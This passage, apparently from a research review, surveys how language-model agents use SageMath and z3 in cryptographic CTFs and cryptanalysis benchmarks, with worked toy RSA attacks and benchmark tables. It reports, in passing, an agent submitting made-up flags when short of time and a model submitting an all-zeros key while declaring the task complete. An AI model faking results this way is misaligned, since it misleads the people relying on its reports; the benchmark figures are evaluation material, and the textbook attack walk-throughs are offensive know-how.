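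Choosing a smaller ε raises the default bound but also enlarges the lattice, which makes LLL slower. Raising X alone does not change the lattice's dimension. In another thread, *small_roots doesn't work with larger X?*, a user who knew part of a prime got no roots with X = 2^165 and β = 0.3, but found one with X = 2^60. For a 1,024-bit modulus, the theoretical limit with β = 0.3 is only N^0.09, or about 92 bits, compared with about 246 bits with β = 0.49.

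Setting β to exactly 0.5 excludes the smaller of the two primes, because the factor must be at least N^0.5 and the smaller prime is always below the square root of N. For N = 187, the smaller prime is 11, which is below √187 ≈ 13.7. A value slightly below 0.5 includes both primes.

### One script or a debugging loop

*Do Agent Architectures Matter for Crypto CTFs?* (Voet, 2026), a student thesis from Delft University of Technology, measured how much it helps a model to see and correct its SageMath errors. Voet tested GPT-5.2 on 74 static challenges from AICrypto, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. In static challenges, the solver receives everything as files and needs no server. The model could run shell commands and SageMath code and submit flags. It had no internet access and was limited to 30 minutes and 30 turns per challenge.

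Voet compared five agent designs, which all used the same model and tools.

| Design | How it works | Solved, out of 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | reads the files, then writes and runs one script | 22 (29.7%) |
| ReAct | alternates between reasoning and running code | 26 (35.1%) |
| ADaPT | splits the task into parts if a direct attempt fails | 25 (33.8%) |
| ReWOO | plans all its tool calls in advance | 23 (31.1%) |
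| LATS | ranks three plans before carrying one out | 23 (31.1%) |

With chain of thought, a single typing mistake in the script ends the attempt. Voet counted the errors in these runs by type.

| Error | Usual meaning in Python | Count |
|---|---|---|
| ValueError | a value of the right type that the function can't accept | 9 |
| TypeError | the wrong type of object | 7 |
| NameError | a name that the program has not defined | 6 |
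| AttributeError | a method or property that the object lacks | 5 |
| SageMath method | misuse of a SageMath method | 3 |
| KeyError | a missing dictionary entry | 2 |
| ImportError | a library or function that Python can't load | 1 |

Voet attributes the failure of 63.6% of runs to engineering problems, such as wrong types and nonexistent methods. But that percentage matches the share of errors in the table (21 of 33), not of runs. If each error ended one run, engineering problems ended 28% of the 74 runs and account for 40% of the 52 failures.

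ReAct can read such error messages and correct the script, but it solved only four more challenges. Many of the crashed scripts would probably have failed anyway, because the attack was wrong or the agent ran out of time or turns. This agrees with Voet's conclusion that the loop mainly improves the programming and adds few new cryptographic ideas.

The gap of four challenges is too small to show that the loop helps at all. Voet ran each design once per challenge. Chain of thought did better than ReAct on classical ciphers, so it solved at least one challenge that ReAct missed, and ReAct must have solved at least five that chain of thought missed. If the two designs were equally good, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. The data make a very large benefit, such as a doubling of the success rate, unlikely, but they aren't enough to rank the five designs.

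The results by challenge type are even weaker. ReAct did best on RSA, with 66.7%. ADaPT's 50% on discrete logarithms and ReWOO's 25% on hashes and stream ciphers each come from a single solved challenge.

The differences in token use and running time are clearer. On the challenges it solved, ADaPT used 93% more tokens on average than chain of thought. LATS ran out of time on 18.9% of challenges and ReAct on 6.8%. Some agents spent turns rereading files or finding out which SageMath functions existed. Voet suggests giving future agents the SageMath documentation.

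### SageMath in research mathematics

A larger study gave the models that documentation, but most hardly used it. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (Snopov and Magai, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested 15 systems on 133 problems from recent mathematical research. Each system attempted every problem once without tools and once with up to 15 tool calls. Eleven of the 15 systems looked up the documentation at most ten times in the entire test.

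All 15 models did better with tools, gaining 9.7 percentage points on average. GPT-5.5 had the best result, rising from 67.7% to 75.2%. Qwen 3.7 Max gained the most, rising from 42.1% to 69.9%, and Kimi K2.7 gained the least, at 1.5 points. In number theory, the field closest to RSA, the average gain was only 4.5 points, from 70%.

Every system improved, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. But SageMath may not account for all of the improvement, because the runs with tools also had different instructions, access to documentation and many more steps, and they used 4.5 to 99 times as many tokens. Snopov and Magai also selected problems that suited calculation in SageMath.

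The systems produced 2,547 error messages. The most common were TypeErrors, with 786, mostly caused by models mishandling SageMath's own number and polynomial types. Another 664 were NameErrors. Each call started a new session, but some models repeatedly used variables defined in earlier calls. Grok 4.3 accounted for 248 of the 336 syntax errors because it repeatedly wrote whole programs on one line.

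Snopov and Magai also measured recovery, the share of failed calls where the next call ran successfully. They counted a call as failed if it stopped with an error, crashed or exceeded the 45-second limit.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Error messages | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 67.7% | 75.2% | 35 | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2% | 73.7% | 33 | 38% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61.7% | 66.9% | 236 | 71% |
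| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.4% | 66.9% | 62 | 16% |
| GLM 5.2 | 53.4% | 62.4% | 139 | 26% |
| Grok 4.3 | 39.1% | 42.9% | 313 | 32% |

Snopov and Magai regard recovery as one of the main differences between effective and ineffective agents, but in these six rows recovery doesn't predict how much a model gains from tools. Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.2 recovered least often and still gained more than Gemini 3.5 Flash. Sonnet's low figure comes largely from retrying calculations that were too long for the time limit. The measure also counts a call as successful if it ran, even if its result was wrong.

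The strongest models usually needed only three or four rounds. Snopov and Magai suggest that these models mostly used SageMath to check answers they had already worked out, while weaker models searched for the answer by calculation and often used up all 15 calls. Tools occasionally did harm, since models solved four problems only when working without them.

GPT-5.5 successfully corrected its own SageMath code while solving a problem that required formulas for two properties of a family of knots. SageMath has no command to compute these properties, so GPT-5.5 calculated related polynomials for small cases. Its first attempt to extract their exponents stopped with a TypeError because SageMath stored the exponents in inconsistent forms. GPT-5.5 fixed the code, found a pattern and tested it on further cases. The resulting formulas were right, although testing a finite number of cases doesn't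 prove them.

### An open model that solved nothing

Another Delft thesis, *Can Large Language Models reason?* (Taneva, 2026), tested Qwen3 32B, an open model small enough to run on two graphics processors, on a few AICrypto challenges that people find easy. The model solved none of them, either in a single reply without tools or as an agent with Python and SageMath. The agent had up to ten attempts of 20 turns each and about 26 minutes per challenge.

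One of the challenges was Greek Cipher, an English text in which each letter is replaced by a Greek one. The agent correctly identified a substitution cipher and mentioned frequency analysis, which matches the most common symbols to the most common letters. It then tried to use Google Translate, which could not work because the text was not Greek and the agent had no internet access. It repeated such calls until it ran out of turns.

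Taneva describes the cipher as matching the two alphabets in order, with α standing for a. But in the ciphertext α stands for k, as in "greek", so solving it does require frequency analysis or guesswork. Claude 4.5 Haiku did this without code in Iordache's tests, so the challenge doesn't require SageMath.

Other failures also had little to do with exact arithmetic. The agent used impossible shifts for Caesar ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. It sometimes broke the required format, so the surrounding program couldn't find the tool call in its reply. When time was short, it submitted made-up flags such as "CTF{example flag}".

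Taneva concludes that open models with around 30 billion parameters are not good enough for this work, and suggests that solving such challenges is often a matter of finding published solutions. The thesis supports a narrower conclusion about one model and one agent program. It doesn't state how many challenges the model attempted, and a trial with a 72-billion-parameter model failed because the conversation exceeded that model's 16,384-token limit.

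### Errors without a message

The error counts by Voet and by Snopov and Magai include only mistakes that stopped a program. A debugging loop can repair these because the error message usually shows the line and the type of problem. Very similar mistakes can produce an error message in one case and a wrong result in another.

| Mistake | Case with an error message | Case without one |
|---|---|---|
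| Using `^` for a power in plain Python | `x^3`, where x is a SageMath polynomial | `44^23 % 187` gives 59 |
| Taking a cube root with floating-point numbers | the number has more than 309 digits | a shorter number gives wrong final digits |
| Forgetting to define a variable | `p` is undefined | `e` already means 2.718… in SageMath |
| Calling `small_roots` incorrectly | the leading coefficient is not 1 | the bound is too low, and the list is empty |

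The `small_roots` function in *Dense univariate polynomials over Z/nZ, implemented using NTL* (Bradshaw, 2007) checks that the leading coefficient is 1 and that 0 < β ≤ 1. It can't check whether β and X suit the attack, because that depends on what the user knows about the secret.

Programmers can catch some silent errors by adding assertions. The line `assert 7*ZZ(d) % 160 == 1` stops the toy program if d is not the inverse of 7. After a successful call to `small_roots`, a similar line can test whether the recovered prime divides n.

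If `small_roots` returns an empty list, the solver can run the same call on a problem with a known answer. For a partly known message, the solver can make up a message with the same known text and an unknown part of the same length, encrypt it with the public key and try to recover it. If `small_roots` finds nothing there either, the parameters are probably wrong. If it recovers the made-up message but not the real one, the solver should check the ciphertext and the supposedly known text. For a partly known prime, the solver can generate two new primes of the same length and hide the same number of bits of one of them.

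## z3 and searches that do not finish

A SageMath command such as `.LLL()` carries out one known procedure, and the user has to know which procedure the problem needs. With z3, the user only describes the conditions a solution must meet, and z3 searches for one. This makes z3 appealing when a model can read a cipher's source code but hasn't found a way to break it. However, even a description of a few lines can start a search that would not finish in any practical amount of time.

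### Unknowns and conditions

A z3 program declares some unknowns, adds conditions on them and starts the search, which has four possible outcomes.

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| sat | z3 found values that meet every condition |
| unsat | z3 proved that no such values exist |
| unknown | z3 gave up or reached its time limit |
| no reply | the search is still running |

The last two don't tell the user whether a solution exists.

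z3 works well on weak random-number generators. Suppose a toy generator stores a state x, a number from 0 to 255. At each step it outputs only x divided by 16, rounded down, and then replaces x with (5x + 3) mod 256. An attacker who sees the outputs 4, 8 and 9 declares the first state as an eight-bit unknown and adds one condition per output. The first output leaves 16 possible states, from 64 to 79. The second leaves 77, 78 and 79, and the third leaves only 77. The next states are 132, 151 and 246, so the attacker can predict that the next output will be 15. To confirm that 77 is the only solution, the attacker adds the condition that x is not 77 and runs z3 again, which returns unsat.

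z3 can turn each eight-bit number into eight true-or-false unknowns, and each condition into clauses, which are short statements such as "a is true or b is false". It then sets one unknown at a time and works out what follows. When it reaches a contradiction, it adds a clause that rules out the combination of values that caused it. Programs that work only with such clauses are called SAT solvers.

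z3 works well when each condition quickly determines many bits, as conditions built from shifts, xor and additions of known constants often do. The generator in Python's `random` module stores 624 numbers of 32 bits each, but every output bit is an xor of stored bits, so an attacker with 624 consecutive full outputs can recover all the stored numbers.

Products of two unknowns are much harder. *SAT and Lattice Reduction for Integer Factorization* (2024) explains how to state factoring in this form, by describing a circuit that multiplies p by q in binary and fixing its output to the bits of n. For 187, which is 10111011 in binary, the last bit shows that both factors are odd. The next bit to the left shows that exactly one factor has a 1 in that place, which is 11 (1011) rather than 17 (10001). Further left, each bit depends on more products and a longer chain of carries, so a guess about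 one bit reveals little about the others.

*Planted-solution SAT and Ising benchmarks from integer factorization* (2026) reports timings for two SAT solvers, Kissat and CaDiCaL. For both, the median time roughly doubled with each extra bit in the factors, which is the same rate at which trial division slows down.

*Factoring semi-primes with (quantum) SAT-solvers* (2019) points out that describing the multiplication differently can change the running time considerably. For example, the program can require that dividing n by p leaves remainder 0, so the solver only has to choose the bits of p. No known description makes it feasible to find the primes of a sound RSA key. The search becomes easier if some bits of the primes have leaked, because the program can fix them in advance. The 2024 paper also combines a SAT solver with Coppersmith's method to use leaked bits of the secret exponent.

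### When 3 × 233 equals 187

Eight-bit numbers in z3 wrap round after 255, as they do in a processor. Given the constraint x × y = 187 for eight-bit x and y, z3 may return 3 and 233, because their product is 699 = 2 × 256 + 187. Every odd x has a matching y, which gives 128 solutions. Only four of these are true factorisations, namely 11 × 17 and 1 × 187 in either order.

Extending both numbers to 16 bits before multiplying prevents this, because the largest possible product, 255 × 255 = 65,025, is below 65,536. If x and y are instead declared as 16-bit unknowns with no upper limit, their product can still wrap round at 65,536. z3 also offers integers of unlimited size, but these can be negative, so −11 × −17 is also a solution. No method can decide, for every equation that multiplies such unknowns together, whether it has a solution.

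The conditions x > 1 and y > 1 should exclude the trivial answer 1 × 187. In z3's Python interface, however, `>` treats eight-bit numbers as signed, so 233 counts as −23. The conditions therefore happen to reject the pair 3 and 233, but they still allow 47 and 53, whose product, 2,491, equals 9 × 256 + 187.

Shifts can cause the opposite error. To describe the toy generator's second output, a model might write `x1 >> 4 == 8`, where `x1` is the second state. In Python, `132 >> 4` is 8. In z3, `>>` copies the sign bit, so the result is 248, and no eight-bit value of `x1` satisfies the condition. z3 then correctly proves that the conditions have no solution, and a model that relies on this result will abandon an attack that works. The function `LShR` performs the intended shift.

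Multiplying 3 by 233 in Python shows that the factors are wrong, but a false `unsat` gives the attacker no values to check. As with an empty list from `small_roots`, the attacker can try a problem with a known answer. They can pick a state, generate its outputs and check whether z3 recovers the state.

### How often models state the wrong problem

Researchers have measured such translation errors mostly on logic and planning problems, not ciphers. They usually report separately how many programs run and how many of those give the right answer (*Draft-and-Prune*, 2026).

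In *Know Your Limits* (2026), models translated legal reasoning problems into z3 programs and had three chances to repair any that failed. Depending on the model, 0% to 28.7% of the programs were still invalid, and 25.5% to 63.2% of the classifications were wrong. Claude had no invalid programs, which the paper attributes to more exposure to z3 code in training. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) covers TLA+, a less common language for describing how computer systems behave. At best, 26.6% of attempts had valid syntax and 8.6% were correct in meaning.

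Error messages help much more with syntax errors than with programs that run but give wrong answers. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) used answer-set programming, another way of stating constraints. Allowing revisions reduced syntax errors from 360 to 18. The number of programs that ran but gave wrong answers rose slightly, probably because the syntax errors had been hiding other mistakes.

*A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on scheduling, travel and logic puzzles. The models wrote programs to solve the puzzles and could revise a program up to five times if it crashed or found no solution. Most of the remaining errors were wrongly stated conditions, such as a meeting window of 9:00 to 16:00 instead of 9:00 to 18:00. Ordinary Python programs did better than z3 programs in 15 of 24 combinations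 of model and puzzle type. Some programs contained no search, because the model had worked out an answer in text and written it into the code.

A model can also silently correct errors in the problem it is translating. *FaithformBench* (2026) tests systems that translate mathematical reasoning into a formal language, using steps with deliberately inserted errors. All the models fine-tuned for this task often corrected the errors without saying so, while general-purpose models did this much less often. This would be a serious fault in cryptanalysis, because the attack often depends on the error. If a puzzle-setter has changed one constant in a standard cipher and the model writes the standard constant from memory, z3 receives a cipher without the flaw.

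Newer models may translate much more reliably. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) reviewed textbook statements that models had translated into the proof-checking language Lean. Among the outputs that compiled, it found translation errors in only 0.5% of GPT-6 Astra's and 1.4% of Claude Opus 5.5's. These rates are lower bounds because the review covered only outputs that an automatic judge had rejected. Both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Source code is also less ambiguous than a legal text, so the older error rates probably don't carry over to ciphers.

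### 191 real ciphers

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, July 2026) tests how models attack published ciphers without deliberately planted flaws. Its 191 tasks cover block ciphers, hash functions, authenticated encryption, digital signatures, public-key encryption and key exchange. Most come from four competitions held by NIST, the US standards agency.

Tier 1 contains 49 schemes with known practical attacks. Tier 2 contains 142 schemes with no known attack that is fast enough to run, including AES, the current standard. Because many of these may be unbreakable in practice, the researchers also made an easy, a medium and a hard version of each, for example by using fewer rounds or shorter keys. A separate challenge set contains seven well-known ciphers, each cut to a number of rounds where the best known attack still takes more than 2^60 operations.

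The model receives the scheme's source code and has two hours to write an attack script. A separate program holds the secret key and answers only the queries that the security definition allows. The script then has another two hours to win against fresh keys. If guessing would succeed half the time, the script has to win at least 17 of 20 rounds, which guessing would achieve about once in 800 attempts. Each model tried every task twice, and one success was enough to count the task as solved.

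| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2 easy | Medium | Hard | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.7% | 35.7% | 23.6% | 16.9% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.5% | 19.3% | 11.4% | 8.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.5% | 17.1% | 8.6% | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.5% | 22.1% | 13.6% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.3% | 14.3% | 9.3% | 8.5% | 4.4% |

Older models did far worse on Tier 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke nine of the 49 schemes, and Claude Haiku 4.5 broke none. Haiku often submitted a key of all zeros and declared the task complete.

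In Tier 1, about 78% of each model's successes exploited the scheme itself, and the rest relied on bugs in the submitted code. In Tier 2, at least one model broke 14 schemes at full strength. The models broke ten of these through bugs, two through gaps in the specification, and two, SpoC and KINDI, through design flaws. The researchers know of no earlier report of either flaw. SpoC skips its first scrambling step when both the message and the accompanying data are empty. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found that two queries then reveal the whole internal state, from which they could work back to the key.

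Three of the paper's eight authors work at Anthropic, which makes three of the five models. Automatic checking leaves little room for bias in the scores. The explanations of why models failed involve more judgement, because they depend on how the researchers read the logs.

### Named the attack, ran the solver

In most of the Tier 1 failures, the model found the right weakness and often the right attack, but ran out of time before it had working code. Fluri and colleagues describe two common causes. Some models chose a harder goal than necessary, such as recovering the whole key when forging one message would have been enough. Others passed the problem to a general SAT, constraint or lattice solver that did not finish, which was GLM-5.2's main failure.

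In Tier 2, the most common failure was running a solver without a time limit. Mythos 5 failed tasks this way on a four-round version of the ChaCha cipher and on two reduced hash functions.

Opus 4.8 did the same on SIMON, a small block cipher, cut from 32 rounds to 18. Each round has three rotations, one AND and three xors, so the whole cipher fits into a few lines of z3. The search is much harder, because the solver has to find all 64 bits of the key together. In the log, Opus 4.8 repeatedly works out that it should use a differential or a meet-in-the-middle attack, but returns to the SAT solver each time. A differential attack encrypts pairs of messages with a chosen difference and uses how that difference passes through the rounds to test part of the key. A meet-in-the-middle attack calculates forwards from the message and backwards from the ciphertext, guessing different parts of the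 key for each half.

z3 is sometimes the right choice. FEAL-4, an old cipher with only four rounds, has a famous differential attack. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 didn't mention the attack. They encoded the cipher in z3, added a few dozen messages with their ciphertexts, and recovered the key. Sonnet 5 recalled the attack but chose z3 anyway, reasoning that the cipher's central function used only xor, modular addition and fixed rotations.

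The choice of solver mattered greatly in a task on AIMer, a Korean signature scheme. The attacker sees the results of processing one secret with several public settings, and each setting supplies more equations. An attack published in May 2026, after the models' training data ends, recovers the secret from 11 settings in about 33 hours. No model recovered it with fewer than 25. Models with the right equations succeeded when they wrote a compact solver, and failed when they used a general library such as SageMath, which ran out of memory or time. The results were erratic, though. Mythos 5 succeeded with 25 settings but failed with an unlimited number, which should have been easier.

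In *CREBench* (2026), a test of reverse engineering on cryptographic programs, experts noted that agents used z3 in cases where people short of time rarely would. These attempts did not always help.

### Sixteen hours instead of two

To test the effect of the time limit, Fluri and colleagues reran Mythos 5 with a 16-hour limit. It broke 47 of the 49 Tier 1 schemes, up from 42. In Tier 2, it broke at least one version of 75 schemes, up from 61. Across all Tier 2 versions, 57 tasks changed from failure to success and 12 changed from success to failure.

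In about 49 of the 57 new successes, the shorter run had already found the weakness. For DME, a key-exchange scheme, the shorter run had derived the complete attack but had not written the code, which ran in seconds once written. For the signature scheme MQDSS, the shorter run had found only an attack that needed 45 processor-hours, while the longer run found one that was almost instant.

This supports the view that implementation was the obstacle, but only for tasks where more time helped. Another 386 tasks failed under both limits. Many of these probably have no practical attack, and in others the model found a break but did not produce a working script.

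Giving models the published attack on each Tier 1 scheme raised Opus 4.8's successes from 36 to 45, Sonnet 5's from 37 to 40 and Mythos 5's from 42 to 44. Opus 4.8 gained most because the papers steered it towards easier goals, so its choice of attack had been limiting it. It is disputed whether models in general fail mainly at choosing the attack or at implementing it.

Even 16 hours is a small budget for this kind of research. Anthropic, which helped build the benchmark, reports that two earlier attacks each cost roughly $100,000 in model use to find with Claude Mythos Preview.

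### Estimating the search first

A model can often time smaller versions of a search to predict that the full one won't finish. For example, if a SAT solver factors a product of two 20-bit primes in one second, and each extra bit doubles the time, as in the measurements with Kissat and CaDiCaL, the model can estimate how long the full search would take.

| Length of each prime | Estimated time |
|---|---|
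| 20 bits | 1 second |
| 30 bits | 17 minutes |
| 40 bits | 12 days |
| 64 bits | about 560,000 years |
| 1,024 bits | more than 10^294 years |

The last row corresponds to a 2048-bit RSA key. An estimate close to the time available needs more care, because solver times vary widely between problems of the same size. Timing several problems at each of several sizes gives a better trend than timing a single pair.

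Timing an attack on a small version of a cipher can also be misleading. Fluri and colleagues report that the best known attacks on AES take about 2^16 operations for five rounds, 2^40 for six and 2^100 for seven. At a billion operations per second, these attacks would take less than a thousandth of a second, 18 minutes and 40 trillion years. A model that had timed only the five-round attack could not have predicted how long the seven-round attack would take.

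When a model can't estimate how long a search will take, it can set a time limit. In Python, `s.set("timeout", 60000)` limits a z3 solver `s` to 60 seconds, after which it normally returns `unknown`. The benchmark's instructions told models to run z3 in the background, because a frozen terminal was the most common reason for failed runs and the usual interrupt command doesn't always stop z3. This keeps the terminal free for another attack, but it doesn't stop the search. The instructions also recommended timing common operations and testing attacks on small cases, but open-ended searches remained a frequent cause of failure.

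*Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter procedure for a team of cryptanalysis agents. A researcher fixes the target and the available computing power before the work starts, so the agents know whether an attack has to fit within, say, 2^40 or 2^52 operations. The agents first break a reduced version of the cipher and run the attack to show that their analysis is right. Then they add rounds or enlarge the cipher. They settle disagreements about a step with a small exact calculation, and they drop a line of attack when a proof shows that its conditions have no solution.

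The team produced 13 practical results on weakened versions of AES-based hashing and Keccak, the hash function behind SHA-3. One solved a public challenge, open for 15 years, to find two messages with the same 160-bit hash after six rounds of a smaller Keccak (SHA-3 has 24 rounds). The attack takes about 2^49 operations, compared with 2^80 for a generic search. It uses a SAT solver only to prove that one choice in the construction was the best possible. Model use for all 13 results cost less than $1,000, not counting the computers that ran the attacks.

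Liu and colleagues published no comparison with agents working without these rules, so it is unclear how much the rules contributed. The six-round success also involved human help. The agents had got no lower than about 2^80 operations and concluded that the problem was impossible. One of the researchers then told them that somebody had already solved it, although no solution had been published. The agents stopped requiring the messages to have a certain symmetry, arranged for the symmetry to appear after the third round instead, and found the attack.

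## Choosing the right attack

With Python and SageMath, a model can calculate exactly with numbers hundreds of digits long, but the result is useless if the attack doesn't fit the problem. Researchers disagree about what holds models back once the arithmetic is right. Wang and colleagues saw models apply familiar attacks without checking whether they would work. In *KryptoPilot*, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) blame a lack of detailed knowledge about published attacks. In the tests by Fluri and colleagues, most models that failed to break a weak cipher had named the right attack but ran out of time writing it.

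### High marks for theory

AICrypto tests theory and practice separately. It contains 135 multiple-choice questions, reworded from university exams and online practice sets, and 30 proof problems from cryptography courses, in addition to its 150 CTF challenges. The models answered the questions and wrote the proofs in text. For the CTF challenges they had Python, SageMath and yafu, and a challenge counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. These are the best results Wang and colleagues report.

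| Task | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | o3, 97.8% | 94.1% (best of three people) |
| CTF challenges | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 56.0% | 81.2% |
| Proofs | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 85.4% | 94.0% |

OpenAI's o3 got three of the 135 questions wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 66 of the 150 challenges even though it could calculate exactly. The models did badly on lattice problems and well on famous flaws, such as the shared modulus in the BlueHens challenge.

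The gap between models and people on the CTF challenges is approximate. The human figure comes from competition scoreboards, which were available for 100 of the challenges, and counts only the top ten participants in each competition, who are often teams rather than individuals.

All 17 models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so their scores are out of date, and later tests are hard to compare with them. In Voet's thesis, GPT-5.2 solved 35% of the static AICrypto challenges with its best agent design, but it had one attempt of 30 turns instead of three attempts of 100. *CTFusion* (2026) used live competitions, where solutions can't have leaked into the training data, but it tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are just as old. They solved 5% to 7% of challenges across all categories, and cryptography was among the hardest.

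*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) reports that, as of mid-2026, agents handle standard cryptographic challenges well but still struggle in live play with challenges that depend on new mathematics. Running a model as an agent raised benchmark scores more than replacing it with the next generation did, but the improvement was smallest on challenges that depend on new mathematics. A program can do the arithmetic for a new kind of problem as easily as for an old one, so something other than arithmetic must make these challenges difficult.

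### Familiar attacks in the wrong place

Wang and colleagues inspected failed attempts by hand and describe several that no calculator could have fixed. In one challenge, xordlp, the goal is to find a secret exponent k. The model o4-mini-high tried an attack that works only if k has very few 1s in binary, without first checking whether k met that condition. A computer can quickly search the 256-bit numbers with exactly four 1s, since there are about 175 million of them, but there are more than 10^75 with 128 1s, which is too many to search.

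In another challenge, o3-high confused arithmetic modulo a prime p with arithmetic modulo p − 1. Both occur in the same calculation, because the powers of a number modulo p repeat after p − 1 steps. Modulo 11, for example, 2^13 equals 2^3 = 8, since 13 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 10. Reducing the exponent modulo 11 gives the wrong answer, 2^2 = 4. Division also differs, since the inverse of 2 modulo 11 is 6, but 2 has no inverse modulo 10 because its multiples leave only even remainders.

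The third example, reiwa-rot13, encrypts a message and a second version of it in which every letter has moved 13 places in the alphabet. One model tried one standard factoring method after another, and GPT-4.1 resorted to brute force. Neither used the relationship between the two messages, which makes factoring unnecessary. With the toy modulus 187, a public exponent of 3 and the 1978 letter numbering, F is 6 and S, 13 letters later, is 19. Their ciphertexts are c₁ = 29 and c₂ = 127. Expanding (m + 13)³ leads to a formula for the first message:

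m = 13 × (c₂ + 2c₁ − 13³) / (c₂ − c₁ + 2 × 13³) mod 187

The top leaves 24 and the bottom leaves 4, so m = 6. Letters in the second half of the alphabet move back 13 places instead of forward. A ten-letter message therefore has 1,024 possible patterns of shifts, and a program can try them all.

Wang and colleagues did not count how many failures were of this kind, but they compared the 85 challenges that have official solutions online with the 65 that don't. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 47% of the first group and 68% of the second, and no other model did better on the first group. The organisers may have published solutions mainly for their harder challenges, but having a solution somewhere in the training data still doesn't seem to help much. The comparison doesn't show whether models would do better if they were given the relevant paper.

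### Nine challenges and their papers

Liu and colleagues tested this with nine difficult challenges, each based on a technique from a particular research paper. They gave GPT-5.1 each challenge with no paper, with the paper's abstract, or with its full text, and the model had to answer in a single reply. The researchers compared its approach with the official solution, and a language model rated its code against a working program. The last column shows the average code rating over the nine challenges.

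| Material | Right approach | Average code rating |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge only | 2 of 9 | 9% |
| With the abstract | 4 of 9 | 13% |
| With the full paper | 9 of 9 | 50% |

Giving the model a paper's abstract can lead it away from the right approach. On a challenge called recovery, the model found the right approach by itself, missed it when given the abstract, and found it again when given the full paper.

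A working program that uses Coppersmith's method needs suitable polynomials for the lattice and the right bound on the unknown, details that a paper's abstract might not give.

However, Liu and colleagues made the hardest decision for the model by picking the relevant paper, so it didn't have to work out which technique the challenge needed. In a competition, the solver has to find that paper among thousands. The abstracts are a partial control because they usually name the technique too. They helped much less, so naming the attack was not enough for these nine challenges. The experiment didn't test whether the model would have found the right paper by searching.

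Even when given the full paper, models did not write good code for two challenges, tss2 and 1515, which scored 10% and 15%. In the logs, models tended to rewrite complicated algorithms instead of using tested implementations, and introduced small errors that broke the attack. The remedy was an exact tool, but the model had to choose to use it.

### Three more out of 52

KryptoPilot, the agent that Liu and colleagues built on these findings, can search the web, two archives of research papers and GitHub while it works. Its instructions call for tested libraries for tasks such as Coppersmith's method, and list 18 code repositories to draw on. It does its mathematics in SageMath. GPT-5.1 handles the hard steps, and a cheaper model handles the routine ones. The researchers filtered the search results to remove published solutions to the challenges.

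On 52 cryptographic challenges from the NYU CTF benchmark, the complete system solved 29, and it solved 26 without the research tool. This small drop suggests that missing knowledge was not the main obstacle.

The difference is also too small to be reliable, because each version attempted each challenge only once. Even if the tool helped on three challenges and hurt on none, all three differences would fall in the same direction by chance one time in four. An older agent, CTFAgent, used its own library of summarised solutions and solved 21 challenges, five fewer than KryptoPilot without research.

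The comparison may understate the value of knowledge for two reasons. The version without the research tool presumably kept the list of recommended libraries, which is also a form of expert knowledge. The challenges also date from 2017 to 2023, so GPT-5.1 may have learned many of the techniques in training. Looking things up could matter more for a newly published attack.

Liu and colleagues' account of the unsolved challenges suggests a different cause from their main explanation. They write that KryptoPilot often misidentified the type of attack a challenge needed. It treated challenges that depend on querying a server as fixed mathematical problems, and it treated every attack as if it would produce a clear result in one round, although some attacks need to combine many small clues. They doubt that more rounds would have helped.

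In one textbook attack, a server decrypts any number with the toy key but reveals only whether the result is even or odd. To decrypt 44, the attacker multiplies it by 2^7, which gives 22 modulo 187, and sends 22 to the server. The server decrypts this to twice the message modulo 187. The result is even if twice the message is below 187. Otherwise it is odd, because the reduction subtracts 187, an odd number, from an even one. Here the server answers "even", so the message is below 93.5. Each further doubling halves the range, and after eight answers the only possible message is 22. A 2048-bit key takes about 2,048 queries. An agent that considers only the public key will be left with a modulus it can't factor, and searching for a better factoring program won't help.

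To search for knowledge, an agent also needs some idea of what to look for. Liu and colleagues describe how KryptoPilot solved a 2022 challenge with a random-number generator that combines two sequences with different moduli. The output reveals the last bits of one sequence and the first bits of the difference between the two. The agent rejected several simpler attacks, then identified a hidden number problem, in which the solver recovers a secret from many equations that are each only partly known. It looked up how to turn these equations into a lattice only after it had chosen this attack, and it used an existing program for the lattice reduction.

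### Live competitions

In six competitions held in 2025, KryptoPilot solved 26 of 33 cryptographic challenges.

| Competition | Solved |
|---|---|
| XCTF Finals | 4 of 4 |
| Qiangwang Challenge (qualifier) | 3 of 3 |
| N1CTF Junior | 4 of 4 |
| QnQSec CTF | 9 of 9 |
| RCTF | 4 of 7 |
| HITCON CTF | 2 of 6 |

The system was the first to solve several of these challenges, and the only participant to solve one of them. Nobody had published solutions yet, so it can't simply have copied them. Its success rate varied widely between competitions, though. It solved all 20 challenges across four competitions and six of 13 across the other two.

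These results show that an agent with exact tools and access to research could compete with good human teams in 2025. They don't show how much access to research contributed, because no version without it took part. The agent's results were weaker at HITCON, which Liu and colleagues call notoriously difficult. This may be because hard challenges depend on an obscure paper, or because they depend on recognizing which paper is relevant.

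### A symmetry in HAWK

CTF challenges have an intended solution, so a model can succeed by recognising it. In July 2026 Anthropic reported two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found on published ciphers, which had no intended solution.

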